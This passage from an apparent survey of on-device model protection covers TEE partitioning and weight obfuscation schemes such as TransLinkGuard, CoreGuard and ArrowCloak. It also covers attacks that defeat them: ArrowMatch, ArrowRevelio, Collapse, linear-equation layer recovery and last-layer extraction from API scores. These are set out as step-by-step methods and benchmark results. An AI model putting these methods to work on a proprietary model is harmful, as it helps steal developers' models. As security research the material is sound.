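For example, let x = (2, 5, 1) and let W have the rows (1, 0), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The correct answer is xW = (21, 11). If the secret order moves the third item to the front, then xπ = (1, 2, 5), and the locked weights have the rows (4, 1), (1, 0) and (3, 2). Multiplying xπ by the locked weights also gives (21, 11), because each number still multiplies the row of weights it belongs with. Someone who copies the locked weights and multiplies x by them in its original order gets (16, 4).

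In *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) proved that this works for a whole transformer if the biases and normalisation settings are in the matching order too. It fails for operations that slide a window across the data, such as convolutions. They suggested using the property to restrict a model to people who have the key, but acknowledged that shuffling is less secure than homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data.

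### One layer from start to finish

Suppose a token reaches a layer as xπ. The firm has shuffled the rows of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so the two shuffles cancel and all three come out in their normal order. Attention then runs as usual. The output projection comes next and has its columns shuffled instead of its rows, so the attention output o leaves as oπ.

The residual connection adds the block's input to its output. Both are in the same order, so the sum is xπ + oπ = (x + o)π. If their orders differed, the layer would add unrelated numbers. Normalisation uses the row's mean and spread, which don't depend on order, and then applies a scale and an offset to each position. The firm therefore shuffles the scales and offsets with π as well.

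In the feed-forward block, the first matrix has shuffled rows, so its output is back in normal order when it reaches the activation function. If the second matrix has shuffled columns, the layer's output is in the secret order again, ready for the next layer.

A designer can also shuffle the queries, keys and values themselves, within limits. Attention has several *heads*, each of which compares its own portion of the queries and keys. *TokenMark* (2024), a watermarking method, therefore requires the shuffle to stay within one head or move whole heads.

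### How TransLinkGuard authorises a request

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives each layer its own secret permutation and stores the permutations in the TEE. Each layer's output is therefore in the wrong order for the next, and the TEE has to reorder it for every request. Someone who copies the model file to another device does not get the permutations needed for this step.

The TEE can't simply take in the layer's output and return it reordered, because an attacker could compare the two and read off the permutation. TransLinkGuard therefore builds the reordering around the second feed-forward matrix, W_b, which ships with its rows shuffled as πᵀW_b:

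1. The accelerator computes a, the input to W_b, and passes it to the TEE in normal order.
2. The TEE adds a random mask m, shuffles the sum and returns (a + m)π.
3. The accelerator multiplies this by πᵀW_b, which gives aW_b + mW_b.
4. The TEE subtracts mW_b, which it or the firm calculated in advance. It then adds the residual, normalises the result and returns it in the order that the next layer needs.

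Step 2 needs both the mask and the shuffle. An attacker could subtract a to find m if there were no shuffle, or compare a with aπ to find π if there were no mask. The attacker can still see what enters the TEE in step 1 and what leaves it in step 4. But to imitate the computation in between, they would have to learn W_b, and the W_b matrices across the network contain about a third of all parameters.

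The TransLinkGuard paper treats W_b as square, so the same permutation can be used on both sides. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, however, a has 14,336 numbers and the layer's output has 4,096. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* therefore describes the system with two permutations per layer.

For authorised users, accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points across five language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues attribute these changes to rounding. Without authorisation, the locked models are about as accurate as guessing. When Zhou and colleagues tested weights locked in this way, a BERT model scored 53.52% at telling positive sentences from negative ones, where guessing would score about 50%. An image classifier scored 0.98% on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, where guessing would score about 1%.

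The TEE performed 0.0115% as many operations as the full 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 3% to 27% for four older partitions. But Li and colleagues counted operations instead of measuring time, and they left out mW_b because the system can compute it beforehand. With fresh noise for every request, computing that product is as large a multiplication as the one moved out of the TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 187 seconds to produce its first token when the TEE computed the product during inference. Mixing a small stored set of noise vectors reduced this to 3.61 seconds, but the reuse lets an attacker recover the permutations.

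### One authorisation for the whole network

TransLinkGuard needs the TEE between every pair of neighbouring layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, this means 155 transfers between the TEE and the graphics card for one pass through the network. ShadowNet, which uses the TEE at every linear layer, would need 448. Largely the same group that designed TransLinkGuard later designed *CoreGuard*, which was presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and needs five transfers.

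CoreGuard uses the same permutation in every locked layer. The TEE puts the data into the secret order once, using the masking procedure described above, and each layer's output is then already in the right order for the next. For a 128-token input, this reduces the data transferred from about 636 megabytes to about 20. At the transfer rate of one gigabyte per second that *CoreGuard* gives for TrustZone, the transfers would take 0.02 seconds instead of 0.64. Fresh noise would also be much more practical, since only one layer needs it.

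Because CoreGuard uses a single permutation, the position of the authorisation matters. If it came at the start, nearly all the layers would share one order and work together as they are. An attacker would only have to train a new first layer to feed them. CoreGuard therefore authorises halfway through the network. The first half ships in its original order and the second half in the secret order, so each half works but the two don't fit together. In tests with the authorisation at different depths, attackers did better when it was near either end.

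Protecting so much of the network is meant to counter a threat that *CoreGuard* calls *foundational capability stealing*. The thief wants the model's general ability with language and reasoning, or its knowledge of a field such as finance or medicine, as a starting point for their own product, rather than its ability to do the victim's particular task. A thief who has chosen the task probably has plenty of data for it, so the CoreGuard tests give the attacker the full training set instead of the usual 1%.

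### Fine-tuning attacks on the locked weights

In the main tests of both systems, the attacker copies the exposed weights into a new model and trains it. The table shows the attacker's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

| Defence | TransLinkGuard tests, under 1% of training data | CoreGuard tests, all training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 |
| Serdab | 1.81 | 8.48 |
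| DarkneTZ | 1.73 | 8.43 |
| SOTER | 1.73 | 8.09 |
| ShadowNet | 2.23 | 1.09 |
| TransLinkGuard | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| CoreGuard | not tested | 1.17 |

On school mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attacker reached 53.07% accuracy against the unprotected model, 6.22% against CoreGuard and 4.05% with black-box access. Running the second half of the network inside the TEE gave an average multiple of 1.18, so shuffling half the model worked as well against this attacker as hiding that half in the TEE. Keeping only task-specific additions in the TEE gave a multiple of 9.59, no better than no defence, because the attacker wanted the backbone, which was left exposed.

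ShadowNet appears to give almost no protection in one column and nearly perfect protection in the other. This is probably because Li and colleagues let the attacker unscramble ShadowNet's weights before training in the TransLinkGuard tests, as the earlier benchmark had done, while *CoreGuard* mentions no such step. The attacker did not unscramble the weights of TransLinkGuard or CoreGuard in either set of tests. The low figures therefore show that scrambled weights are a poor starting point for training, but not that they are hard to unscramble.

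The baseline is also unusually low, because the black-box attacker knew only the architecture and evidently started from untrained weights. As with SOLID, the results are therefore less informative about a firm that fine-tuned a public model.

Both papers also test attacks on the authorisation step. Against TransLinkGuard, the attacker discarded W_b and trained a replacement. With Llama 2, this scored 4.91% on a reading-comprehension task, compared with 4.51% for black-box access. Discarding W_b wasted useful information, since all its rows were available and only their order was missing. Against CoreGuard, an attacker trained a substitute for π on the TEE's inputs and outputs. The resulting models scored between 0% and 3.5%, never above the black-box baseline, so the attack was a weak one.

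### Counting the possible keys

The security argument in both papers starts from the number of permutations. A row of d numbers can be ordered in d! ways, so a random guess is right with probability 1/d!. For d = 4,096, d! has 13,020 digits, so nobody could try every order.

But an attacker may be able to work out the order one row at a time. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper because each letter keeps its frequency. A permutation has the same weakness if an attacker can recognise individual rows. Comparing each of 4,096 shuffled rows with each of 4,096 candidates takes about 16.8 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Giving every layer its own permutation, as TransLinkGuard does, multiplies this work by the number of layers, rather than by another 4,096! for each layer, because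 the attacker can solve the layers separately.

*CoreGuard* adds an argument based on Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies some modern encryption. The task is to find a secret from linear equations whose answers contain small errors. The paper considers an attacker who has an approximate copy of W_b and sees the exact matrix in shuffled order, and it writes the relation between them as

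shuffled matrix = π × (approximate copy) + error

This has the form of a Learning With Errors problem, but not every problem of that form is hard. Encryption schemes based on Learning With Errors use modular arithmetic and random matrices chosen to make the problem hard. The CoreGuard argument omits the modular arithmetic. Without it, a small error leaves each shuffled row close to its own approximate copy, so the attacker can look for the nearest match.

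Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, solved this matching problem for a different kind of defence. Model merging combines fine-tuned models by adding up their weight changes, and some developers shuffle or rescale their weights to stop others from merging their models. The attacker scores each shuffled row's similarity to each row of the public model, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to places, to find the pairing with the best total score.

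They also show that the algorithm finds the exact permutation if the change from fine-tuning is less than half the smallest distance between the public matrix and any other ordering of its rows. The change was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the weights. Two nearly identical rows would break the condition, but swapping them would hardly affect the model. In one set of tests on eight image tasks, a defence that shuffled feed-forward neurons and rescaled attention weights reduced a merged model's average accuracy on the protected task from 67.23% to 5.49%. The attack restored it to 66.39%.

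### What a shuffle leaves visible

Permutation locking changes where weights are but not what they are. An attacker who reads πᵀW has every value in the matrix, and each row is intact. Each column contains its original values in a different order, so its length, its average and its whole distribution are the same as before. The relationships between columns survive too, because

(πᵀW)ᵀ(πᵀW) = WᵀW

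The attacker can therefore calculate the exact angle between any two columns of the original matrix without knowing π. For a matrix with shuffled columns, such as the output projection, the attacker can do the same for any two rows.

In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied encrypted inference in which a server hides its weights from a client by shuffling each layer's outputs. They include STIP in this family of methods. Shuffling preserves the sorted list of values in each column of the weight matrix, and these lists were enough to identify a model and trace it to the model it came from. Their attacker needs one more query than the layer has inputs to obtain the lists, whereas the owner of a phone with a permutation-locked model can read them from memory.

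Once the attacker has identified the public model, they can match its rows and columns with the intact ones in the locked model. ArrowMatch does this by comparing their directions, and Zhou and colleagues include the same step in a broader attack. Their surrogates averaged 90.59% accuracy against TransLinkGuard's weight shuffling over ten combinations of model and task, compared with 91.11% when every weight was exposed and 62.51% with black-box access. Permutation locking therefore gives a model fine-tuned from public weights, like the insurance firm's, very little protection against a thief who tries to undo it.

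Without a related public model, the attacker has no reference copy to match against, but they may not need the original order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) points out, for a related kind of system, that weights recovered in an unknown order still work if consecutive layers share the same shuffle. All the locked layers in CoreGuard share one, so the attacker only has to find the permutation that joins the two halves. If some positions in the hidden dimension have unusually large weights throughout the network, they might help line up the halves. Neither the TransLinkGuard nor the CoreGuard paper reports such an attack.

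## Undoing weight masks by comparison with the public model

Scaling and shuffling weight columns does not change their directions, and fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. A masked column on the user's phone therefore usually points in almost the same direction as the public column it came from, so an attacker who has the public model can compare the columns to undo the mask.

### How far fine-tuning turns a column

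*Game of Arrows* (Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) measured these changes in three transformers. One measure was cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its public original (about 2 degrees), 0.80 from the next-nearest public column (about 78 degrees), and 0.995 from a randomly chosen one.

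The gap is this wide because each column has hundreds of coordinates, and unrelated vectors in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Fine-tuning would have to turn a column by tens of degrees before an attacker was likely to confuse it with another.

The firms in these tests trained their models lightly, with three passes through the data for the language models and ten for the image classifier. Longer training would presumably change the columns' directions more. But a model that moves far from the public model also loses some of the general ability that made the public model worth using, so Wang and colleagues expect the directions to stay close to the original ones.

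### Matching columns with ArrowMatch

Their attack, ArrowMatch, has three steps:

1. Compare each exposed column with every column in the same layer of the public model, and give it the position of the one nearest in direction.
2. Rescale it to the length of that public column.
3. Train the resulting model briefly on the victim's answers to a small set of queries, which corrects the remaining errors in length.

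Suppose a public layer has the columns (4, 3) and (0, 5), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 2.9) and (0.1, 5). The firm multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The accelerator receives (0.2, 10) and (12.3, 8.7), which look nothing like the public weights. The cosines of the angles between them are:

| Exposed column | Public column (4, 3) | Public column (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
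| (0.2, 10) | 0.616 | 0.9998 |
| (12.3, 8.7) | 0.9996 | 0.577 |

The first and second exposed columns are clearly swapped. The public column (4, 3) has length 5, so the attacker shrinks (12.3, 8.7) to that length and gets (4.08, 2.89). This is much closer to the private column (4.1, 2.9) than to the public one. The attacker took only the position and length from the public model. The direction, which contains most of what the firm's training added, came from the phone.

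Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on BERT, the image transformer ViT, and two sizes of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it against four defences described in earlier sections and against Tempo, a cloud training system that combines scaling with shuffling. The attacker had the usual small query budget. The table shows the surrogate's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

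| Defence | Attacker trains on the disguised weights as they are | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| None (white-box baseline) | – | 1.70 |

The middle column shows results from the same kind of test that made TransLinkGuard look almost as good as full shielding, in which the attacker trains on the disguised weights without trying to undo the disguise. For ViT on CIFAR-100 with TransLinkGuard, this attacker reached 5.37% accuracy, while ArrowMatch reached 89.89%. Accuracy was 92.76% when every weight was exposed and 44.08% with black-box access.

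ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right place. Even SOTER, which also kept 20% of the layers' weights inside the TEE, barely hindered it. TSQP did slightly better than the others because it trains the victim to be less similar to the public model, but making the two very different would reduce the victim's accuracy.

Fine-tuning with LoRA did not change the outcome. When the firm trained a rank-16 adapter and then disguised the resulting weights, ArrowMatch averaged between 1.66 and 1.70 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.75 times with no defence.

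### ArrowCloak's shared vector

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns each column before shuffling it. The TEE or the firm first makes a secret vector v by adding up the layer's private columns in secret proportions:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

Each column wᵢ then becomes

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. In the terms used for the basic masks, this is a rank-1 mask combined with scaling and shuffling.

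Removing the mask takes little computation because every column uses the same v. For column i, the accelerator returns pᵢXwᵢ + qᵢXv. The TEE computes Xv once for the whole layer, then subtracts qᵢXv from each column's output and divides by pᵢ. In a 4,096-wide layer, Xv takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for XW.

The repair worked well against ArrowMatch. The average cosine distance between a disguised column and its public original rose to about 0.90, nearly that of a random pair. Surrogates averaged 1.10 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.65 times under the best older defence. Some individual results were worse. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ViT surrogate reached 68.53%, against a baseline of 51.92%.

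But ArrowMatch analyzes each column separately, and ArrowCloak was designed to defeat this approach. An attacker who knows how ArrowCloak works also knows that every column in the layer contains some multiple of the same vector.

### The argument from Learning With Errors

Besides the experiment, Wang and colleagues argued that recovering the weights would mean solving Learning With Errors, a problem *CoreGuard* also appealed to. In this problem, a solver gets a random matrix A and the matrix B = AS + E, and has to find the secret S despite the small random errors in E.

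The argument starts from an equation that is certainly true. Let W̃ be the disguised matrix and M the secret matrix that would undo the disguise, so that W̃M is the victim's matrix. Then

W_pub = W̃M + (W_pub − W_vic)

The attacker knows W_pub and W̃, which take the places of B and A. The secret is M, and the errors are the small changes from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues converted these matrices to whole numbers and checked that the changes roughly followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough.

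Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the argument doesn't establish how hard ArrowCloak is to break. To prove that a new scheme is at least as hard to break as a known problem is to solve, a designer has to show that anybody who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Writing the scheme in the form of the known problem shows only the reverse, that anybody who could solve the problem could break the scheme. Sorting a list of numbers, for instance, is easy even though it can be written as a search for the shortest route through points on a line, and finding shortest routes is very hard in general.

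The conversion to whole numbers also has an error. It multiplies every matrix by the same scaling factor before rounding, so the product W̃M contains this factor twice and W_pub only once, and the two sides of the equation no longer match. In addition, Learning With Errors assumes that A is uniformly random and independent of E, but here the victim's weights determine both.

The check on the spread of the errors was also easy to pass, because it applied to the scaled-up numbers and a large enough scaling factor pushes any change past the threshold. Liu and colleagues found that every layer of their six victim models passed it. All 73 protected layers of BERT also passed the bell-curve test, but only one of 48 in ViT and none in two image generators did.

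The attack that Liu and colleagues developed shows that the scheme itself is breakable, which a broken proof alone would not. It recovered the order of BERT's columns perfectly, although BERT had passed every check. The researchers also built an artificial victim whose changes followed a bell curve by design, and recovered 99.91% of its columns.

### Removing the shared vector with ArrowRevelio

ArrowCloak's mask shifts every column parallel to a single vector, v. If v pointed straight up, the mask would raise or lower the tip of each column by a different amount, but someone looking down from directly above would not see this movement. They would see columns that differ from the originals only in length and order, and ArrowMatch can already undo those differences.

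The attacker doesn't know which way v points, but can estimate it from the disguised weights. The vector v is a sum of many columns, so it tends to be long, and varying amounts of it appear in every column of the layer. It therefore dominates the differences between columns. The attack, called ArrowRevelio, has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from every disguised column, and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to find the strongest direction u.
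2. Remove the component along u from every disguised column and every public column.
3. Pair up what remains by cosine similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm so that each public column gets exactly one partner.
4. For each pair, find the numbers p and b that make p × (public column) + b × u fit the disguised column best. Then subtract b × u from the disguised column and divide by p.

The estimated direction becomes more accurate as layers get wider. Liu and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the ratio of the private weights' interference to the mask's strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of columns. In the worst layer across the three classifiers they measured, the interference was less than 0.06% of the mask's strength, and the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

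Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio needs no queries to the app and no training. It took 11.5 seconds for BERT. Across six combinations of model and task, it correctly matched between 99.92% and 100% of the disguised columns to their public counterparts. The table shows how the reconstructed classifiers performed. SST-2 is the task of telling positive sentences from negative ones.

| Model and task | Victim's accuracy | Reconstructed model's accuracy | Same answer as victim |
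|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The copy of a model that outlines growths in medical images agreed with the victim model on 98.35% of the output. The copies of two image generators were less exact. Given the same prompts and random seeds, their pictures scored 0.61 and 0.85 for structural similarity to the victims' pictures, where 1 means identical. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over the many steps a generator takes to make a picture. A copy of a language model that writes long answers might have the same problem, but none of the six tasks involved generating text.

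The attack also depends on having the right public model. When Liu and colleagues used a GPT-2 with the same architecture that somebody else had trained from scratch, they recovered only 0.09% of the correspondences, and the reconstructed model did little better than guessing. This is the clearest evidence that these attacks would fail against a model with no public ancestor. Keeping the ancestor's name secret still wouldn't help, because on the measure Liu and colleagues used to choose between candidates, the true ancestor scored 0.805 and the unrelated model 0.009.

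### Masks of higher rank

An obvious fix for ArrowCloak is to use several secret vectors instead of one. With r vectors, the mask moves each column in r directions, and the attacker has to find and remove them all.

The r strongest directions in the disguised matrix were much stronger than the rest, so the attacker could easily tell how many belonged to the mask. The attack identified the mask's rank correctly in all 72 of BERT's main weight matrices, for every rank tested up to 512.

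However, the attacker can't tell the private weights from the mask within the removed directions, so the fit in step 4 in effect fills this gap with the public model's weights. This hardly matters when one direction out of 768 is missing, but when 512 are missing, two-thirds of each column's directions come from the public model. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2. Its last column compares the number of arithmetic operations the TEE needs to remove the mask with the number it would need to run the protected layers entirely inside the TEE.

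| Rank of mask | Columns matched correctly | Same answer as victim | TEE's work, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. But a mask of rank 512 requires at least as much computation in the TEE as running the layers there without a mask. At rank 256 the TEE does half the work, and the copy still agrees with the victim about three-quarters of the time. Liu and colleagues didn't train the reconstructed models on the app's answers, as ArrowMatch does. That step might well raise the agreement at the higher ranks, so the table probably overstates how well the defence works.

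### Comparing several recordings with Collapse

ArrowRevelio works from a single recording of the disguised weights. Zhou and colleagues built an attack, Collapse, for systems that change their keys, and aimed it at the most general combination of the four basic masks:

(W + S + L)DΠ

They assumed that the sparse mask S stays the same while the low-rank mask L, the scaling D and the shuffle Π change with each key. Each new key gives the attacker another copy of the same private weights, masked differently.

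The first stage puts the columns of different recordings into the same order, without using the public model. The attacker takes, for example, 32 columns from each of two recordings and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns span. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns and each low-rank mask has rank 2, the count is 36, with 32 from the originals and 2 from each mask. Each column in the first set whose original is missing from the second adds one. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then removes one column from each set at a time to find which pairs come from the same original. The attacker adds the layer's remaining columns in the same way.

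In the second stage, the attacker removes the low-rank masks using two pairs of recordings. Within a pair, different groups of columns come from different private weights but contain the same mask directions, so the directions the groups share are those of the masks. Each pair reveals the unmasked weights in every direction except the few that its own masks cover. The two pairs' masks cover different directions, so each pair reveals the directions that the other misses.

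In the third stage, the attacker matches the cleaned columns to those of the public model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and estimates their lengths. The sparse mask probably altered the entries that differ unusually from the public values, so the attacker replaces them with those values. The attacker then finishes the copy by training it briefly on the victim's answers.

Changing the keys helps the attacker in the second stage. With one recording, an attacker has to fill the masked directions with public weights, but with four recordings they can calculate the private weights in those directions too. Using a fixed key keeps this extra information from the attacker, but it doesn't stop ArrowRevelio.

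This method can only remove masks up to a certain rank. It needs the columns and masks to be independent, which takes about six times as many dimensions as the mask's rank. In BERT's 768-wide layers, that would allow ranks up to about 128, and the example that Zhou and colleagues work through has rank 2. A mask of rank 128 already requires the TEE to do a quarter of the work of full shielding, so the defender has little scope to block the method by raising the rank.

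Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse on BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across the published schemes they tested, the surrogates' accuracy averaged 1.45 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.46 times when every weight was exposed. Average accuracy was 90.33% against ArrowCloak, 90.63% against LoRO's low-rank masks and 90.54% against NNSplitter's sparse ones. With all four masks at once it was still 89.97%, about one percentage point below the white-box baseline. They ran each experiment only once, so the small differences between schemes mean little, but all four accuracies are more than 27 points above the black-box baseline, a gap far too large to be noise.

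They also tested each stage of the attack separately, using BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack aligned all the columns correctly, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity, and found the altered entries of the sparse mask with over 99% precision and recall.

The untested version of the attack targets systems that also change the sparse mask. The attacker repeats the counting test on small random selections of rows. Selections that avoid every altered entry give the lowest count, and the attacker uses the others to locate the alterations.

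### Mixing rows and columns

Collapse works because each exposed column still comes from one private column. The pairwise mixing that Zhou and colleagues propose breaks this link, and their full scheme applies it to the rows too. If M₁ and M₂ are secret matrices that do the blending, the TEE sends

XM₁ and M₁⁻¹(W + S + L)M₂

When the accelerator multiplies them, M₁ and its inverse cancel. The TEE then undoes M₂ and subtracts the effect of the two additive masks. Both steps take little computation because each row of M₁ and M₂ has only a couple of non-zero entries.

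Against this scheme, Collapse averaged 1.00 times the black-box baseline over nine combinations of model and task, with individual results ranging from 0.78 to 1.31. As with ConvShatter, a score below 1.00 means only that the disguised weights were a poor starting point. The test therefore shows that Collapse fails in its existing form, but little else.

ArrowCloak looked about as good when its designers tested it against an attack made for older schemes. Blending columns may not be enough without also blending and shuffling the rows. An equal blend of two perpendicular columns of the same length lies 45 degrees from each, while the next-nearest public column is usually much further away. An attacker could probably identify both columns by looking for the two closest public columns instead of one. Blending and shuffling the rows makes this comparison much harder, because the coordinates of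 the disguised columns no longer match up with those of the public ones. The security of the full scheme therefore seems to depend mainly on whether an attacker can undo the row mixing, which the experiments don't address.

### Masks based on a hardness assumption

MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released at the end of July 2026, instead uses masked matrix products to run transformers with around 70 billion parameters, according to a short summary on zkSecurity, a site that collects links about cryptography. The security of these products rests on Learning With Errors and a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise.

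MOSAIC apparently hides both the weights and the user's input. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system for private inference, tested MOSAIC's code on one trusted graphics card and three untrusted ones. MOSAIC needed three untrusted cards because its masked weights take up about 290 gigabytes. It also generates masks during each request, which a system must do to hide the data passing through it.

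If a mask looks random to anyone who can't solve the underlying problem, comparing the masked weights with the public model doesn't help remove it. ArrowCloak was designed to have this property but doesn't. In an appendix that Liu and colleagues summarise, Chiang and colleagues also criticised ArrowCloak's proof. They observed that replacing the real changes from fine-tuning with fresh random noise gives results that can be told apart from ArrowCloak's, which shouldn't be possible if the proof were right.

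MOSAIC does not solve the phone app's problem, however, because its trusted side is a data-centre graphics card. It also seems to add some noise to the model's outputs, which *Maverick* claims to avoid. According to the discussion on zkSecurity, MOSAIC matches ordinary 16-bit inference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One reader there objected that a single benchmark can hide small errors and that the harder test is how they build up over a long answer.

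## Recovering layers from the data that cross the boundary

The attacks on weight masks rely on comparison with a public model. An attacker who can see both the input and output of a hidden linear layer doesn't need a public model, because the layer's weights are the only unknowns in a set of linear equations.

### Solving for a hidden layer

Suppose the TEE hides a small matrix W with the rows (3, 1) and (4, 2). The attacker sees that the input (2, 1) produces (10, 4) and that (1, 1) produces (7, 3). Subtracting the second input and output from the first shows that (1, 0) would produce (3, 1), the first row of W. Subtracting that row from (7, 3) leaves the second row, (4, 2).

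A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million unknown weights. Each token's vector provides 4,096 equations, one for each output, so 4,096 tokens provide as many equations as there are unknowns. If no token's vector is a combination of the others and there is no noise, the matrix X that contains them is invertible, and

W = X⁻¹Y

A layer with a bias takes one more token. The total is about 4,096 tokens, or 32 prompts of 128 tokens each, and a laptop can solve the equations in seconds. Zhao et al. (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that solving for a linear model usually takes one to four queries per parameter. Here, one token's vector is enough for 4,096 parameters because the attacker sees every output of the layer.

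The vectors in a running model may not span the whole space. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found that the final hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small, which have 768 entries, span only 757 dimensions. An attacker who only watches can't learn what a layer would do in the missing directions, but a copy can answer ordinary prompts without this information. An attacker who controls the accelerator can also choose the inputs. Sending the TEE a 1 followed by 4,095 zeros makes it return the first row of W.

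In any partition that hides a single linear layer between two offloaded ones and passes the activations unmasked, an attacker can recover the hidden layer from its inputs and outputs. Multiplying the layer's output by a secret number, as SOTER does, would still let the attacker recover the layer up to that factor.

An attacker can use the same equations to recover a shielded adapter. If the accelerator computes XW and the TEE returns (XA)B in the clear, the attacker can solve for AB from 4,096 tokens. They can't separate A from B, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, but the product is enough to copy the adapter. Returning the sum XW + (XA)B instead doesn't help, because the attacker can subtract XW. The adapter's low rank doesn't change the number of tokens needed, because a rank-8 adapter has far fewer weights but each of its outputs contains only eight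 independent numbers.

### Activation functions, rounding and longer hidden stretches

If the TEE applies the activation function before it returns the result, this makes little difference for a single layer. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so every positive output still gives the attacker an exact equation. If half the outputs are positive, the attacker needs about twice as many tokens.

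Hiding several layers in a row helps much more, because the attacker no longer sees the data between them. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) deals with ReLU networks whose raw final outputs are visible. Its attack recovers the hidden layers by searching for inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off, and it often has to cross many such points to find all of one neuron's weights. The last layer is easier to recover, because once the attacker has the earlier layers, they can solve for it with a linear system built from the queries already made.

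*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovers an entire transformer block, including attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network. The attacker knows the architecture, chooses the input vectors and sees only the last token's output. The attacker first uses least squares to find the combined effect of the attention heads, then infers the feed-forward network's inputs and recovers that network. After separating the individual heads, the attacker adjusts all the parts together to fit the recorded outputs.

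The largest block had vectors of 256 entries and just over a million parameters. At that size the attack took 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, about 67 to 120 times the rate for a visible linear layer of the same width. At the attack's rate, one block of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with roughly 220 million parameters, would take 57 to 103 million queries, though the rate was still falling as the blocks grew.

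An attacker is in nearly the same position when a phone's TEE hides one whole block and everything around it runs outside the TEE. But Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks without positional encodings, which most language models use to represent token order, so the attack may need changes before it works on a real block.

Rounding makes the copy less exact but doesn't prevent the attack. On new inputs, the recovered blocks' outputs differed from the originals' by at most 0.8% in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and by about two parts in a quadrillion in 64-bit arithmetic. The attacker can collect more equations than unknowns, so that rounding errors partly average out, and can choose perpendicular input vectors, so that solving the equations doesn't magnify the errors. Rounding most affects methods that measure how the output curves after a tiny change in the input, because they divide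 the rounding error by the square of that change. Zheng and colleagues instead fitted a larger network to widely spaced inputs and calculated the curvature from it.

### When only the final scores are visible

Someone using a model through an online interface can send only text and sees, at most, scores for the next token. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of several commercial models with only this access. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer turns a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 possible tokens. All the score vectors therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace, and an attacker who collects slightly more than 4,096 of them can count its dimensions. Despite the model's 16-bit rounding, the count was within two of the true number.

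The same calculation yields the layer's weights multiplied by an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. That matrix remains unknown because the attacker sees the layer's outputs but not its inputs. For OpenAI's ada and babbage models, extracting the layer's whole weight matrix in this form cost less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

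Scores alone reveal much less about the layers underneath. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a small network whose inputs occupied only 8 of 64 dimensions, and showed that 87.5% of the weights in one hidden matrix could change freely without affecting any output. Noise barely changed the count of dimensions, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

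Carlini and colleagues explained why earlier methods for extracting whole networks did not work on commercial language models. Among other reasons, the models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make small changes to the input, and they are far larger than any network extracted before. Partitioning removes the first obstacle because vectors cross the boundary in both directions, and it reduces the second by dividing the hidden part into small pieces. A partitioned model with unmasked activations can therefore be easier to steal than one on a remote server.

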